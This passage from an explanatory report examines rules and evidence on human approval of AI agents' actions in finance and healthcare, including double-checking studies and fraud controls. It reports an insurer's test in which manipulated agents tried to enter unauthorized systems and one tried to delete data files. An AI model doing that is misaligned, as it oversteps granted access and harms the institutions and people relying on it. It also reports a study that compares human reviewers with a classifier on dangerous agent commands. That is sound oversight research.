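The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", which GFMA had objected to. It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior clerk may assume that it would hesitate before doing something outrageous.

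A case in the final report supports the caution. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The practices remain voluntary, but Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), commenting on the June draft in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, expected them to influence supervisors. A bank without any triggers should therefore probably prepare to explain why it has none.

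#### The OCC and the FCA in November

On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing AI. Federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence". The framework creates no enforceable requirements or new supervisory expectations, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

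The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The same reasoning applies to the hospital, where a simple script that has a bank password deserves more attention than an excellent model that doesn't.

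According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human involvement, roughly a witness ("human-in-the-loop") and a monitor with the authority and practical ability to intervene ("human-on-the-loop"). A bank may choose between them by considering the consequences, the agent's autonomy, the number of actions and whether staff can reverse them. A wire transfer to a new foreign account could have serious consequences and be hard to reverse, so an examiner might well ask why nobody approves it. The OCC prepared the framework itself with the help of AI and had a person review, edit and approve the text.

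Three weeks later the FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or offer agents for financial services. Policy Authority's *AI Agent Governance*, a commentary from a compliance software business, reads the FCA as applying existing obligations in full. It adds that the FCA wants evidence that controls operate, not just a written policy. If that reading is right, a British bank keeps all its duties when an agent replaces a clerk, but still chooses which transfers need a person.

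### Access to patient records

The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information held by American hospitals, health insurers and their contractors. Hospitals must restrict access to "persons or software programs" to which they have granted access rights, so an agent may read or change a chart if the hospital has given it that right. The rule does not require a second person to approve each change.

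The rule does require a hospital to be able to trace who did what. It must assign each user a unique name or number, verify the identity of anyone or anything seeking access, and record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. It must also protect the data from improper alteration or destruction. If the agent changes 400 allergy records in ten minutes under a nurse's login, the log will attribute the changes to the nurse, and the hospital would struggle to argue that it was tracking identity as the rule intends.

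Every hospital also needs a procedure for obtaining necessary patient information in an emergency. Break-glass access is a common way to meet this duty, but the rule doesn't require it or specify who must approve its use. Because the hospital must make the information available, an approval gate that kept an unconscious patient's allergies locked until a manager responded could itself put the hospital in breach. The rule gives no general permission to alter information in an emergency, so a hospital could reasonably let a doctor open any chart immediately while keeping its usual controls on deletion.

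Hospitals must keep their Security Rule documentation for six years. The rule does not set a separate period for raw activity logs, so many hospitals will have to choose one. Logs of an agent's changes are worth keeping for as long as the approval records that refer to them.

The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a major revision of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025 and took comments until 7 March. At present some security measures are "addressable", meaning a hospital can document why a measure is unreasonable in its circumstances and use an alternative. The proposal would remove most of that flexibility and make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory, with limited exceptions. It would also require hospitals to separate administrative accounts from those people use for ordinary work, but it would not generally require a second approver.

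The proposal is not binding until the department issues a final rule. Under the proposed timetable, the rule would take effect 60 days later, and hospitals would have another 180 days to comply with most of it. The hospital can prepare now by giving its agent a separate identity, which the existing rule favours.

Treatment orders fall under separate rules, which hospitals must meet to take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The person responsible for a service must authenticate the entry about it in the medical record, and practitioners must authenticate their orders promptly. Prompt authentication can still come after the action has taken place. For example, a doctor who signs an agent's note in the evening takes responsibility for it but did not witness what it caused at noon.

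For most drugs, the hospital needs an order from a practitioner responsible for the patient. Flu and pneumococcal vaccines are an exception, which nurses may give under a physician-approved policy after checking whether the vaccine could harm the patient. Hospitals may also use standing orders for other treatments if medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders approve them and keep them under review, and a practitioner still authenticates each use in the patient's record. These arrangements resemble scoped grants because experts agree in advance on what staff may do in defined cases, and everything else goes to a doctor.

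### Signatures, prescriptions and drug disposal

#### Who can sign an FDA record

Drug makers and clinical trial researchers have to keep certain records for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). When those records are electronic, Part 11 of the agency's regulations sets out what makes a signature valid. The record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as "reviewed" or "approved". The system must link the signature to its record so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record. The hash in the hospital's approval gate serves much the same purpose.

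An electronic signature must belong to one individual whose identity the organisation has verified, so an agent can prepare a record for signature but can't sign it in its own name. Signatures that don't use biometrics need at least two components, such as a user name and a password. The organisation must also manage these signatures so that misusing a colleague's would take at least two people working together. Giving an agent a signing password would defeat that condition.

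Part 11 also requires time-stamped audit trails that preserve the earlier version of any changed record. Since 2003 the FDA has said it will use discretion in enforcing some Part 11 provisions, including the audit trail requirement, while still enforcing the other regulations that require the records. Part 11 does not specify which records need a signature, and it does not cover ordinary hospital charts merely because they are electronic.

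The manufacturing rules do specify who must check certain steps. They also settle whether a machine can replace one of the two people, which is an awkward question under NIST's dual-authorization control. When a worker adds an ingredient to a batch of medicine, a second person must verify it. When automated equipment adds the ingredient, one person's verification is enough, so the machine replaces only the first worker. The hospital could apply the same principle to payments, although an agent is harder to check than a weighing machine because it can misread an email.

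#### Two people to grant the power, one to use it

The most explicit two-person rule in American healthcare applies to granting a practitioner the power to sign electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioids. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) introduced the rule in 2010, in Part 1311 of its regulations.

In a hospital, the department that checks practitioners' identities lists those who may prescribe, and two people must approve the list. The list then goes to a separate department, where one person enters the permissions and another logs in to confirm them. A smaller practice must designate at least two people to manage access. One enters the permission, and the other, who must personally hold a DEA registration, completes it with two-factor authentication.

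A software administrator who wanted to create a false prescriber would therefore need someone else's help. The hospital could have its agent draft the list or check it against licensing records, but the regulation requires a person to give each approval. If the agent used an administrator's credential, the log would look correct even though one of the people whose judgement the rule requires had not taken part.

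Once a doctor has the permission, no second person has to approve each prescription. Staff may enter the details, but only the doctor may sign, after seeing the details on the screen and using two of three factors: something they know, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a physical device. The doctor may not let anyone else use the device or password. If an agent prepares the prescription, the doctor acts as the witness, which the law requires for every controlled drug.

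The DEA requires a two-person check where one mistake can produce thousands of bad prescriptions. The same reasoning supports a second approval for changes to the hospital's payment rules.

#### Expired vials and leftover morphine

The practice of having two nurses witness the disposal of a controlled drug at a sink has less legal basis than many staff assume. Federal regulations do require two employees when a hospital destroys controlled drugs from its stock on the premises, such as a box of expired morphine vials from the pharmacy. Both must watch until nobody could recover the drug, and the form recording the destruction must include both names and signatures.

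In 2014 the DEA explained that its rules on destroying stock do not cover what is left of a drug after a patient receives a dose, such as the 6 mg left in a vial after a 4 mg dose. The hospital must still record what it disposed of, and the DEA urged hospitals to guard against theft. It noted that most hospitals had adopted policies requiring two people to witness and record the disposal. The second witness is therefore a requirement of hospital policy, not federal law. State law may be stricter, so a hospital should check it before changing the practice.

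### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Of the laws covered here, only the European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of AI as such. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, prices life or health insurance, or helps prioritise emergency patients. The list doesn't include an agent that pays a hospital's suppliers, and the Act expressly excludes fraud detection from its credit assessment category.

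Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

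Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The overseer can be a witness or a monitor, but the oversight measures must match the risk. For example, a bank could let a high-risk system assess loan applications while trained staff monitor it, provided they are really able to intervene.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by, for instance, comparing a face on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is meant to prevent a false match from leading straight to an arrest or a refusal of entry. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the cases where a mistake would be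 most serious.

A hospital might need this double check if it used face recognition to find a missing patient on its cameras. It would not need one to confirm a nurse's identity by fingerprint at a drug cabinet, because the Act treats confirming a claimed identity differently from searching for an unknown one. The system's logs must record who verified each result. Under the Act's preamble, the system may record each person's check automatically, and the requirement should not cause unnecessary delay.

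These duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including biometric identification and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Until the duties apply, a European hospital that requires two people to confirm a face match is following its own policy, unless another law applies.

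### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Action covered | Human approval required? | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 and the 1977 control provision (law) | Transactions that affect a reporting company's accounts | No; management can authorise in advance | Support for management's yearly assessment |
| Security guidelines for national banks (binding) | Access to customers' information | No; the bank must consider dual control | Written security programme |
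| PCI DSS 3.7.6 (contract) | Manual handling of unencrypted keys for stored card data | Yes, two people | Documented key procedures |
| Market Access Rule (law) | A broker's orders to an exchange | No; automated checks come first | Description of controls, annual review, chief executive's certificate |
| FSB practices (guidance) | Actions by financial firms' agents | Recommended at risk-based triggers | Audit trail of agents' transactions |
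| OCC framework (guidance for examiners) | National banks' use of AI | No; oversight may rise with the consequences | No binding requirement |
| HIPAA Security Rule (law) | Access to electronic patient information | No | Activity records; required documentation for six years |
| Medicare hospital conditions (binding on participants) | Most drug orders | Yes, one practitioner; vaccines and standing orders can follow approved protocols | Dated, timed and authenticated record |
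| 21 CFR Part 11 (law) | Electronic signatures on FDA-required records | Depends on the rule that requires the record | Signer's name, time and meaning of signature |
| FDA manufacturing rules (law) | Adding ingredients to a drug batch | Yes; a second person, or one person if equipment adds them | Batch record |
| 21 CFR Part 1311, access (law) | Granting power to sign controlled-drug prescriptions | Yes, at least two people | Access changes, for two years |
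| 21 CFR Part 1311, signing (law) | Issuing an electronic controlled-drug prescription | Yes, the practitioner | Signed prescription, for two years |
| DEA destruction rules (law) | Destroying controlled-drug stock on site | Two employees must watch | Form with both signatures |
| Leftover doses (usually hospital policy) | Discarding what a patient did not receive | No federal witness rule; state law may differ | Record of the disposal |
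| EU AI Act, Article 14 (law, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Use of high-risk AI systems | Not for each action; people must be able to intervene | System logs, for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) (law, from December 2027) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Yes, two people, with exceptions | Logs naming those who verified the match |

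## Whether a second reviewer catches mistakes

The FDA wants a second person to verify each ingredient in a batch of medicine because that person may notice an error the first one missed. Most research on how often this happens comes from hospitals, where two nurses commonly check a medicine before one of them gives it. The studies vary in quality and partly disagree, but they suggest that a second reviewer catches fewer errors than most people would guess, especially if the first reviewer has already told them the answer.

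### Two reviewers who each miss 20%

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 bad payments and two reviewers check each one. Each reviewer alone would miss 20%, so the first misses 200. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second misses 20% of those 200, and 40 bad payments (4%) go out.

Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first one's answer half the time, perhaps because the screen shows a green tick beside a trusted colleague's name. Of the 200 payments the first reviewer missed, the second approves 100 without looking and checks the other 100, missing 20. That makes 120 bad payments, or 12%, three times as many as before. If each reviewer misses a share m of errors and the second copies a share c of the time, then

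share missed by both = c × m + (1 − c) × m²

When c is 1, the hospital is paying two people to do the work of one.

Two reviewers can miss the same bad payment even when neither copies the other. If one bad invoice in five is forged too well for anyone to detect on screen, both reviewers will miss that fifth, however carefully they work.

The formula also assumes that the first reviewer tries as hard as they would alone. People often make less effort on a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. If both reviewers relax and each misses 35% of the bad payments, and the second still copies the first half the time, almost 24% go out, compared with 20% under a single careful reviewer.

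### Independent and primed checks on the ward

In an independent check, the second nurse reads the doctor's order, works out the dose for the patient's weight and examines the syringe without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "This is 4 mg of morphine, can you check it?" The second nurse then looks for 4 mg of morphine and will probably agree if the syringe contains it, even if the doctor ordered 0.4 mg. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for an answer one already has.

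Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, looked for every study up to October 2018 that measured double-checking in hospitals. They found 13. Only three reported whether the checks were independent or primed, and none measured harm to patients. The team rated three of the 13 as good, but one of those recorded only how often nurses did the check.

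In the other two good studies, two nurses also did better than one, although only one result was statistically significant. In a Finnish hospital, observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses on a simulated patient, with two planted errors. When one nurse checked, 9% noticed the wrong dose and 54% the wrong drug. When two checked, 33% noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug.

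The pairs who double-checked were handling insulin and the others midazolam, a sedative, so nurses' habitual caution with insulin may explain some of the gap. The difference between the two errors is probably more informative. Nurses can spot a wrong drug by reading the label, but they have to redo the arithmetic to find a wrong dose, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose.

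The review also included two larger trials, but both counted errors in flawed ways. In a 1992 trial on wards for older patients, which covered 129,234 doses, staff recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. Some of those counts relied on staff voluntarily reporting their own mistakes. In a trial of 5,238 insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their errors anonymously, while researchers found the other group's errors in the medical records. Although this method favours double-checking, the benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many injections.

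Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to show that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation that recommends selective double-checking, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. ISMP agreed that good studies were scarce but didn't think hospitals should therefore give up independent checks they use judiciously. Both positions are compatible with the evidence, since a lack of good studies can't show that a check is useless.

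#### What nurses in Sydney did

A later study, published in 2021, examined independent checks in ordinary practice. In 2016, Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University and her colleagues followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers recorded 5,140 doses for 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

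Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses performed one for only 36 (1%). They performed a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the rest. The policy set out the procedure step by step and included a flow chart, so vague instructions were probably not why nurses did so few independent checks.

Where the policy required a second check, nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with the check and 71 without it. These rates are more than 200 times those of the 1992 trial, largely because the Sydney team used observers and counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except lateness. Most such errors are minor. A hospital that estimates its reviewers' performance from reported errors alone could misjudge their performance badly.

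The comparison is weaker than the total suggests, because nurses skipped or cut short the required check for only 231 doses. The results are also consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The comparison is still fairly good evidence that primed checks don't prevent most errors, but it provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because hardly anyone did them.

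Second checks had better results when nurses chose to request them. For 1,577 lower-risk doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to request a second check, and they did so for about a quarter. Errors occurred in 29 per 100 of the double-checked doses and 37 per 100 of the others. Nurses chose which doses to have checked, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, asking a colleague for help with a particular calculation gives them a real question to answer, which a routine request for a signature does not.

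Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need it. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines. Researchers followed 4,417 children there over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. The result is reassuring, but other changes in the unit during that time could have hidden a small effect. The ISRCTN trial register lists a British study of whether wards can cut back routine double-checking safely enough to justify a full randomised trial, which would be a stronger test.

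Some evidence does support double-checking. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, found that units that double-checked only high-risk medicines had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every preparation. However, units that did no double-checking did not differ clearly from those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks were preventing the errors. The units also reported on themselves.

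### A trial of truly independent checks

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues required nurses to check independently, which they may rarely do in practice, in a trial reported in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (March 2026). Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used both single and independent double checking, in random order, while giving medicines with planted errors. The simulations included 1,160 doses and 640 chances to detect an error.

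| Nurses | Errors detected by one nurse | Errors detected with independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Overall, the second nurse helped. Single nurses missed 33.7% of errors, while pairs missed 22.3%. If the two nurses' mistakes were unrelated, pairs would have missed only about 11%. The earlier formula gives the observed rate if the second nurse copied the first about half the time, but these nurses were told to check separately. Reduced effort and errors that are hard for everyone to catch are more likely explanations than copying.

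The benefit came entirely from experienced nurses. For nurses with less than five years' experience, double checking made no statistically significant difference, and the trial found signs of social loafing. They detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They were also better than their experienced colleagues at checking alone, so lack of skill doesn't explain the result.

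Westbrook's article gives more prominence to the finding that individual nurses did worse in pairs than to the finding that pairs did better overall. A hospital deciding whether to keep a second check needs the overall result, because patients benefit when either nurse catches an error. It also has to consider that the independent check took about five more minutes for each set of medicines, and that most nurses told the researchers it wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

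These results suggest having an experienced controller review the hospital's $240,000 payment, starting from the invoice and the supplier's file. The screen could prompt the controller to enter the account number from the hospital's own records before it displays the number the agent proposed.

### Signatures for steps that nobody checked

A second signature doesn't show which steps the second person checked. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff handled an opioid, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list. Just under half checked the dose, and each of the other items was completed by fewer than 30%. Yet participants caught or avoided a median of six of the eight problems in the exercise, so they were paying attention to something other than the list.

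Urgency probably makes this worse. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that the double check could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but neither recognised it as wrong.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses omit these checks. The reasons included interruptions, a heavy workload, having no colleague available and a belief that the dose was low-risk. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work. The same could happen in an accounts department if a junior clerk has to approve a payment that the finance director asked the agent to make.

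Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks only for higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and space to do them independently. Training and visual reminders increased compliance in some of the studies, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Better compliance also doesn't guarantee better detection, since a nurse can sign when reminded without looking at the syringe.

### Anthropic's 1,053 testers

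In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest comparison of how people and software respond to approval prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, approving or rejecting its commands. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

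The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
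| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this study, having a person review whatever the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, so a reviewer can add less to an automated check than their overall catch rate suggests.

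Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue for software agents. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline if the testers who saw many prompts were also the fastest workers.

The result is a poor guide to how a trained bank or hospital reviewer would perform. The prompts interrupted testers who had come to write code. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about dangerous commands, and none of their own code, money or patients were at risk. A payment checker's main task is to look for bad payments, and a checker may have to explain to a manager why they approved one. The nurses in Westbrook's trial are a closer comparison. Working alone, they detected about two-thirds of the planted errors.

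Other features of the study may have made the testers look better than people in ordinary work. The dangerous commands were easy to recognize, and people usually take more care when they know they are being watched. The decline over a session is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere, because a controller who answers 200 similar requests a week faces the same repetition.

Anthropic designed the study to evaluate its own product, so a replication by an outside group would be valuable. The comparison also needs false-alarm rates for both sides, because a reviewer who rejected every command would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless.

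Even a catch rate as low as the testers' can justify a check on a large payment. The earlier estimate assumed that the controller catches half of the bad payments, so a $10 check on a $240,000 payment pays for itself if more than one payment in 12,000 is bad. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about one in 3,300. The same check on a $200 payment would pay for itself only if more than a third of such payments were bad.

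### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transfer that sent out almost $900 million by mistake. The bank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. The principal wasn't due for another three years and was supposed to stay inside the bank.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the procedure in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), its ruling in the dispute that followed. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay only the interest in this kind of transaction. Staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account". Unless they overrode the default, the software would send the principal to the lenders.

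Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure for such transfers, which adds a second reviewer to maker-checker. An employee of an Indian contractor entered the payment, the contractor's team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval.

*Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the Flexcube screen. A box labelled "PRINCIPAL" had a tick and an internal account number beside it, under an instruction to overwrite the default settlement. It looked as though the principal would stay in the bank, but to keep it there the user also had to select the lines labelled "FRONT" and "FUND", and nobody had. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning gave no amount, and the staff expected some money to leave because they were paying interest.

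All three reviewers believed the "PRINCIPAL" box was enough. Their mistakes weren't independent, because each of them checked the same screen against the same wrong idea of how the software worked. In the formula's terms, c was close to 1, even though no one had to copy anyone else. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved the payment too.

If the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank instead of the settings, a reviewer expecting $7.8 million would almost certainly have noticed $900 million. A simple rule could also have held any outgoing payment that differed from the interest due.

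Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a trial court allowed them to keep it in 2021. The Second Circuit overturned that decision in September 2022, partly because the lenders had notice of the mistake. The reversal doesn't vindicate the approval procedure, because three people had reviewed the payment and missed the error, which then took two years of litigation to correct.

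### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias, or trusting a computer too readily, can cause two kinds of mistake. A controller might approve a payment because the agent marked the supplier "verified", even though the screen also shows that the account number changed eleven minutes ago. Or the controller might never look at the account's history because the agent raised no alarm. The agent's summary influences the controller the way the first nurse's remark influences the second nurse in a primed check.

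Experience doesn't necessarily teach people to disregard a program's bad recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn this even after receiving an explanation of how the program worked and using it over several rounds. The article also notes that people sometimes rely on algorithms too little, and that millions of users have easily spotted ChatGPT's factual errors. People are probably much more likely to notice an error if they already know the right answer or can look it up.

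Trusting an agent is often reasonable. If it is right about 999 payments in 1,000, a controller who overrules it on a vague suspicion will usually be wrong. Suppose that ten payments in 10,000 are bad, and that a warning sign, such as an unusual invoice layout, appears on nine of the ten bad ones and on 5% of the good ones. The controller will see the sign about 509 times, and about 500 of those will be false alarms. After a few months of phone calls that find nothing wrong, most people would stop treating the sign as a warning.

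When errors are rare, people also tend to stop looking sooner because they seldom find any. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in pictures of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

A controller who reviews 20 payments a day, one in 1,000 of them bad, will see a bad payment about once every ten weeks. The nurses in the 2026 trial had more than one error to find for every two doses, so their detection rates were probably higher than they would be on a ward, or than a controller's would be in an accounts department. An agent that makes fewer mistakes worsens this problem, because its reviewer gets less practice at finding them.

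### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. In 2022 he argued that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that because the policies assume people can, they give agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty systems.

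Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan. A hospital that followed the same principle would need to know how many bad payments its controllers catch, because showing that a controller approves each large payment wouldn't be enough to justify using its agent.

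Walter (2023) accepts much of the evidence but concludes more narrowly that organisations should use human monitors only where tests have shown that they prevent harm in that specific case. Walter also criticised the draft EU AI Act for ignoring possible human error in supervision. This criticism doesn't fully apply to the final Act, which tells overseers to stay aware of automation bias. But awareness is a weak remedy, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers find. The Parliament Magazine article proposes making such tests compulsory.

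Another reply is that reviewers may be failing because of their tools. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface concealed the evidence they needed. Citibank's screen concealed such evidence. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's observation that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, which an employer could change. Giving them fewer cases and better evidence might therefore improve their performance, although Green's demand for proof would also apply to the improved process.

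The kind of judgement also matters. Much of the research that worries Green is about forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer cannot verify at the time. But a controller can phone a supplier to check whether it changed its bank account. The objection is much weaker when the witness makes that call than when the witness only reads the agent's explanation and decides whether it sounds right.

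A hospital can test its own controllers by planting forged changes of bank details among the real requests and blocking any that get through at a later step. This also makes bad requests more common, which may help keep the controllers alert. The test has to be fairly large, because if controllers miss 10 of 50 planted requests, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The hospital should also plant some requests that the agent or its automated reviewer has already mistaken for genuine, since those are the ones a human witness needs to catch.

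## Whether a witness deters fraud and makes someone answerable

A controller who catches only half of all forged requests may still deter a dishonest clerk, who can't know which requests will be caught. Even without ever spotting an error, a witness could deter fraud and be the named person who has to explain the payment if it goes wrong.

If a controller must witness each payment, a clerk who wants to pay a fictitious supplier can't act alone. The clerk must deceive the controller or recruit them, and a controller who refuses to join can report the plan. Assigning controllers at random makes the fraud harder. If the system picks one of four controllers for each payment and the clerk has bribed one of them, the chance that five fraudulent payments all reach the accomplice is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. A resubmitted payment should go back to the same controller, because otherwise the clerk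 could cancel and resubmit each payment until it reached the accomplice.

Replacing the clerk with an agent can weaken this protection, because a dishonest controller no longer needs the clerk's help. The controller can email the agent a forged invoice and then approve the payment it prepares. Nobody can bribe the agent, but deceiving it may be easier than recruiting a clerk.

### Collusion and controls in 2,402 frauds

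The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has published studies of fraud by insiders since 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud ran for a year before anyone detected it.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
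|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half of these frauds involved collusion, so the need for an accomplice doesn't stop everyone. The accomplices were often outsiders, such as suppliers or customers. A clerk who takes a share of a real supplier's inflated invoices still has to get them past the controller, but these invoices look much more convincing than ones from a company that doesn't exist.

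ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls together. Another possible explanation is that bigger thefts need more people. The survey can't show how many thieves a witness deters, because it includes only frauds that were committed and caught. Suppose ten employees would each steal $55,000 alone. A witness requirement deters nine of them, and the tenth recruits a colleague and steals $125,000. Total losses fall from $550,000 to $125,000, but the survey would show the requirement alongside an unusually large theft.

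The detection figures give some indirect support for deterrence. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. A thief who asks a colleague to join in takes a real risk of being reported, although the survey doesn't record how many of those employees had turned down such an invitation.

ACFE also compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls, which did not include dual approval. The nearest was management review, with a median loss of $84,000 where it existed and $186,000 where it didn't. For surprise audits, the figures were $74,000 and $149,000. ACFE mostly describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, but it once says they "reduced" losses by more than a third on average, a causal claim the data can't establish.

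The result for codes of conduct shows why. Organisations with a code had half the median loss of those without one, but a document that most employees read once is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Organisations without a code probably differ in other ways. Many are small, and only 16% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees held surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones.

Better detection can produce the same pattern. In a hypothetical example, three hospitals monitor their payment data and three don't. In each group, one hospital loses $20,000 to fraud, one loses $80,000 and one loses $300,000. Monitoring exposes all three frauds in the first group, for a median loss of $80,000. In the second group, nobody notices the $20,000 theft, so the median of the two known losses is $190,000. Monitoring appears to have cut losses by more than half, even though it prevented none of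 the fraud. ACFE adds to the problem by asking each investigator for only their largest case.

Some of these controls very likely work. A company could measure how well one works by introducing it at randomly chosen branches first and comparing their losses with those at the other branches, while auditing all branches equally thoroughly.

The investigators also identified a lack of controls as the main weakness in 33% of the frauds, and the overriding of existing controls in 19%. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds but caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. A junior witness is unlikely to deter a finance director who can overrule them or switch off the approval gate.

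### Punjab National Bank's shared passwords

In February 2018, a fraud came to light at a single branch of Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-run banks. *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (Narayan, 2018) put it at $1.77 billion and attributed it to a failure of institutional controls.

The branch, in Mumbai, issued letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that the bank will repay a customer's loan if the customer doesn't. It sent them over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. Overseas branches of other banks, most of them Indian, then lent money based on these guarantees. According to Onmanorama (2018), the bank and prosecutors alleged that a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, had issued fraudulent guarantees for years for companies controlled by the jeweller Nirav Modi.

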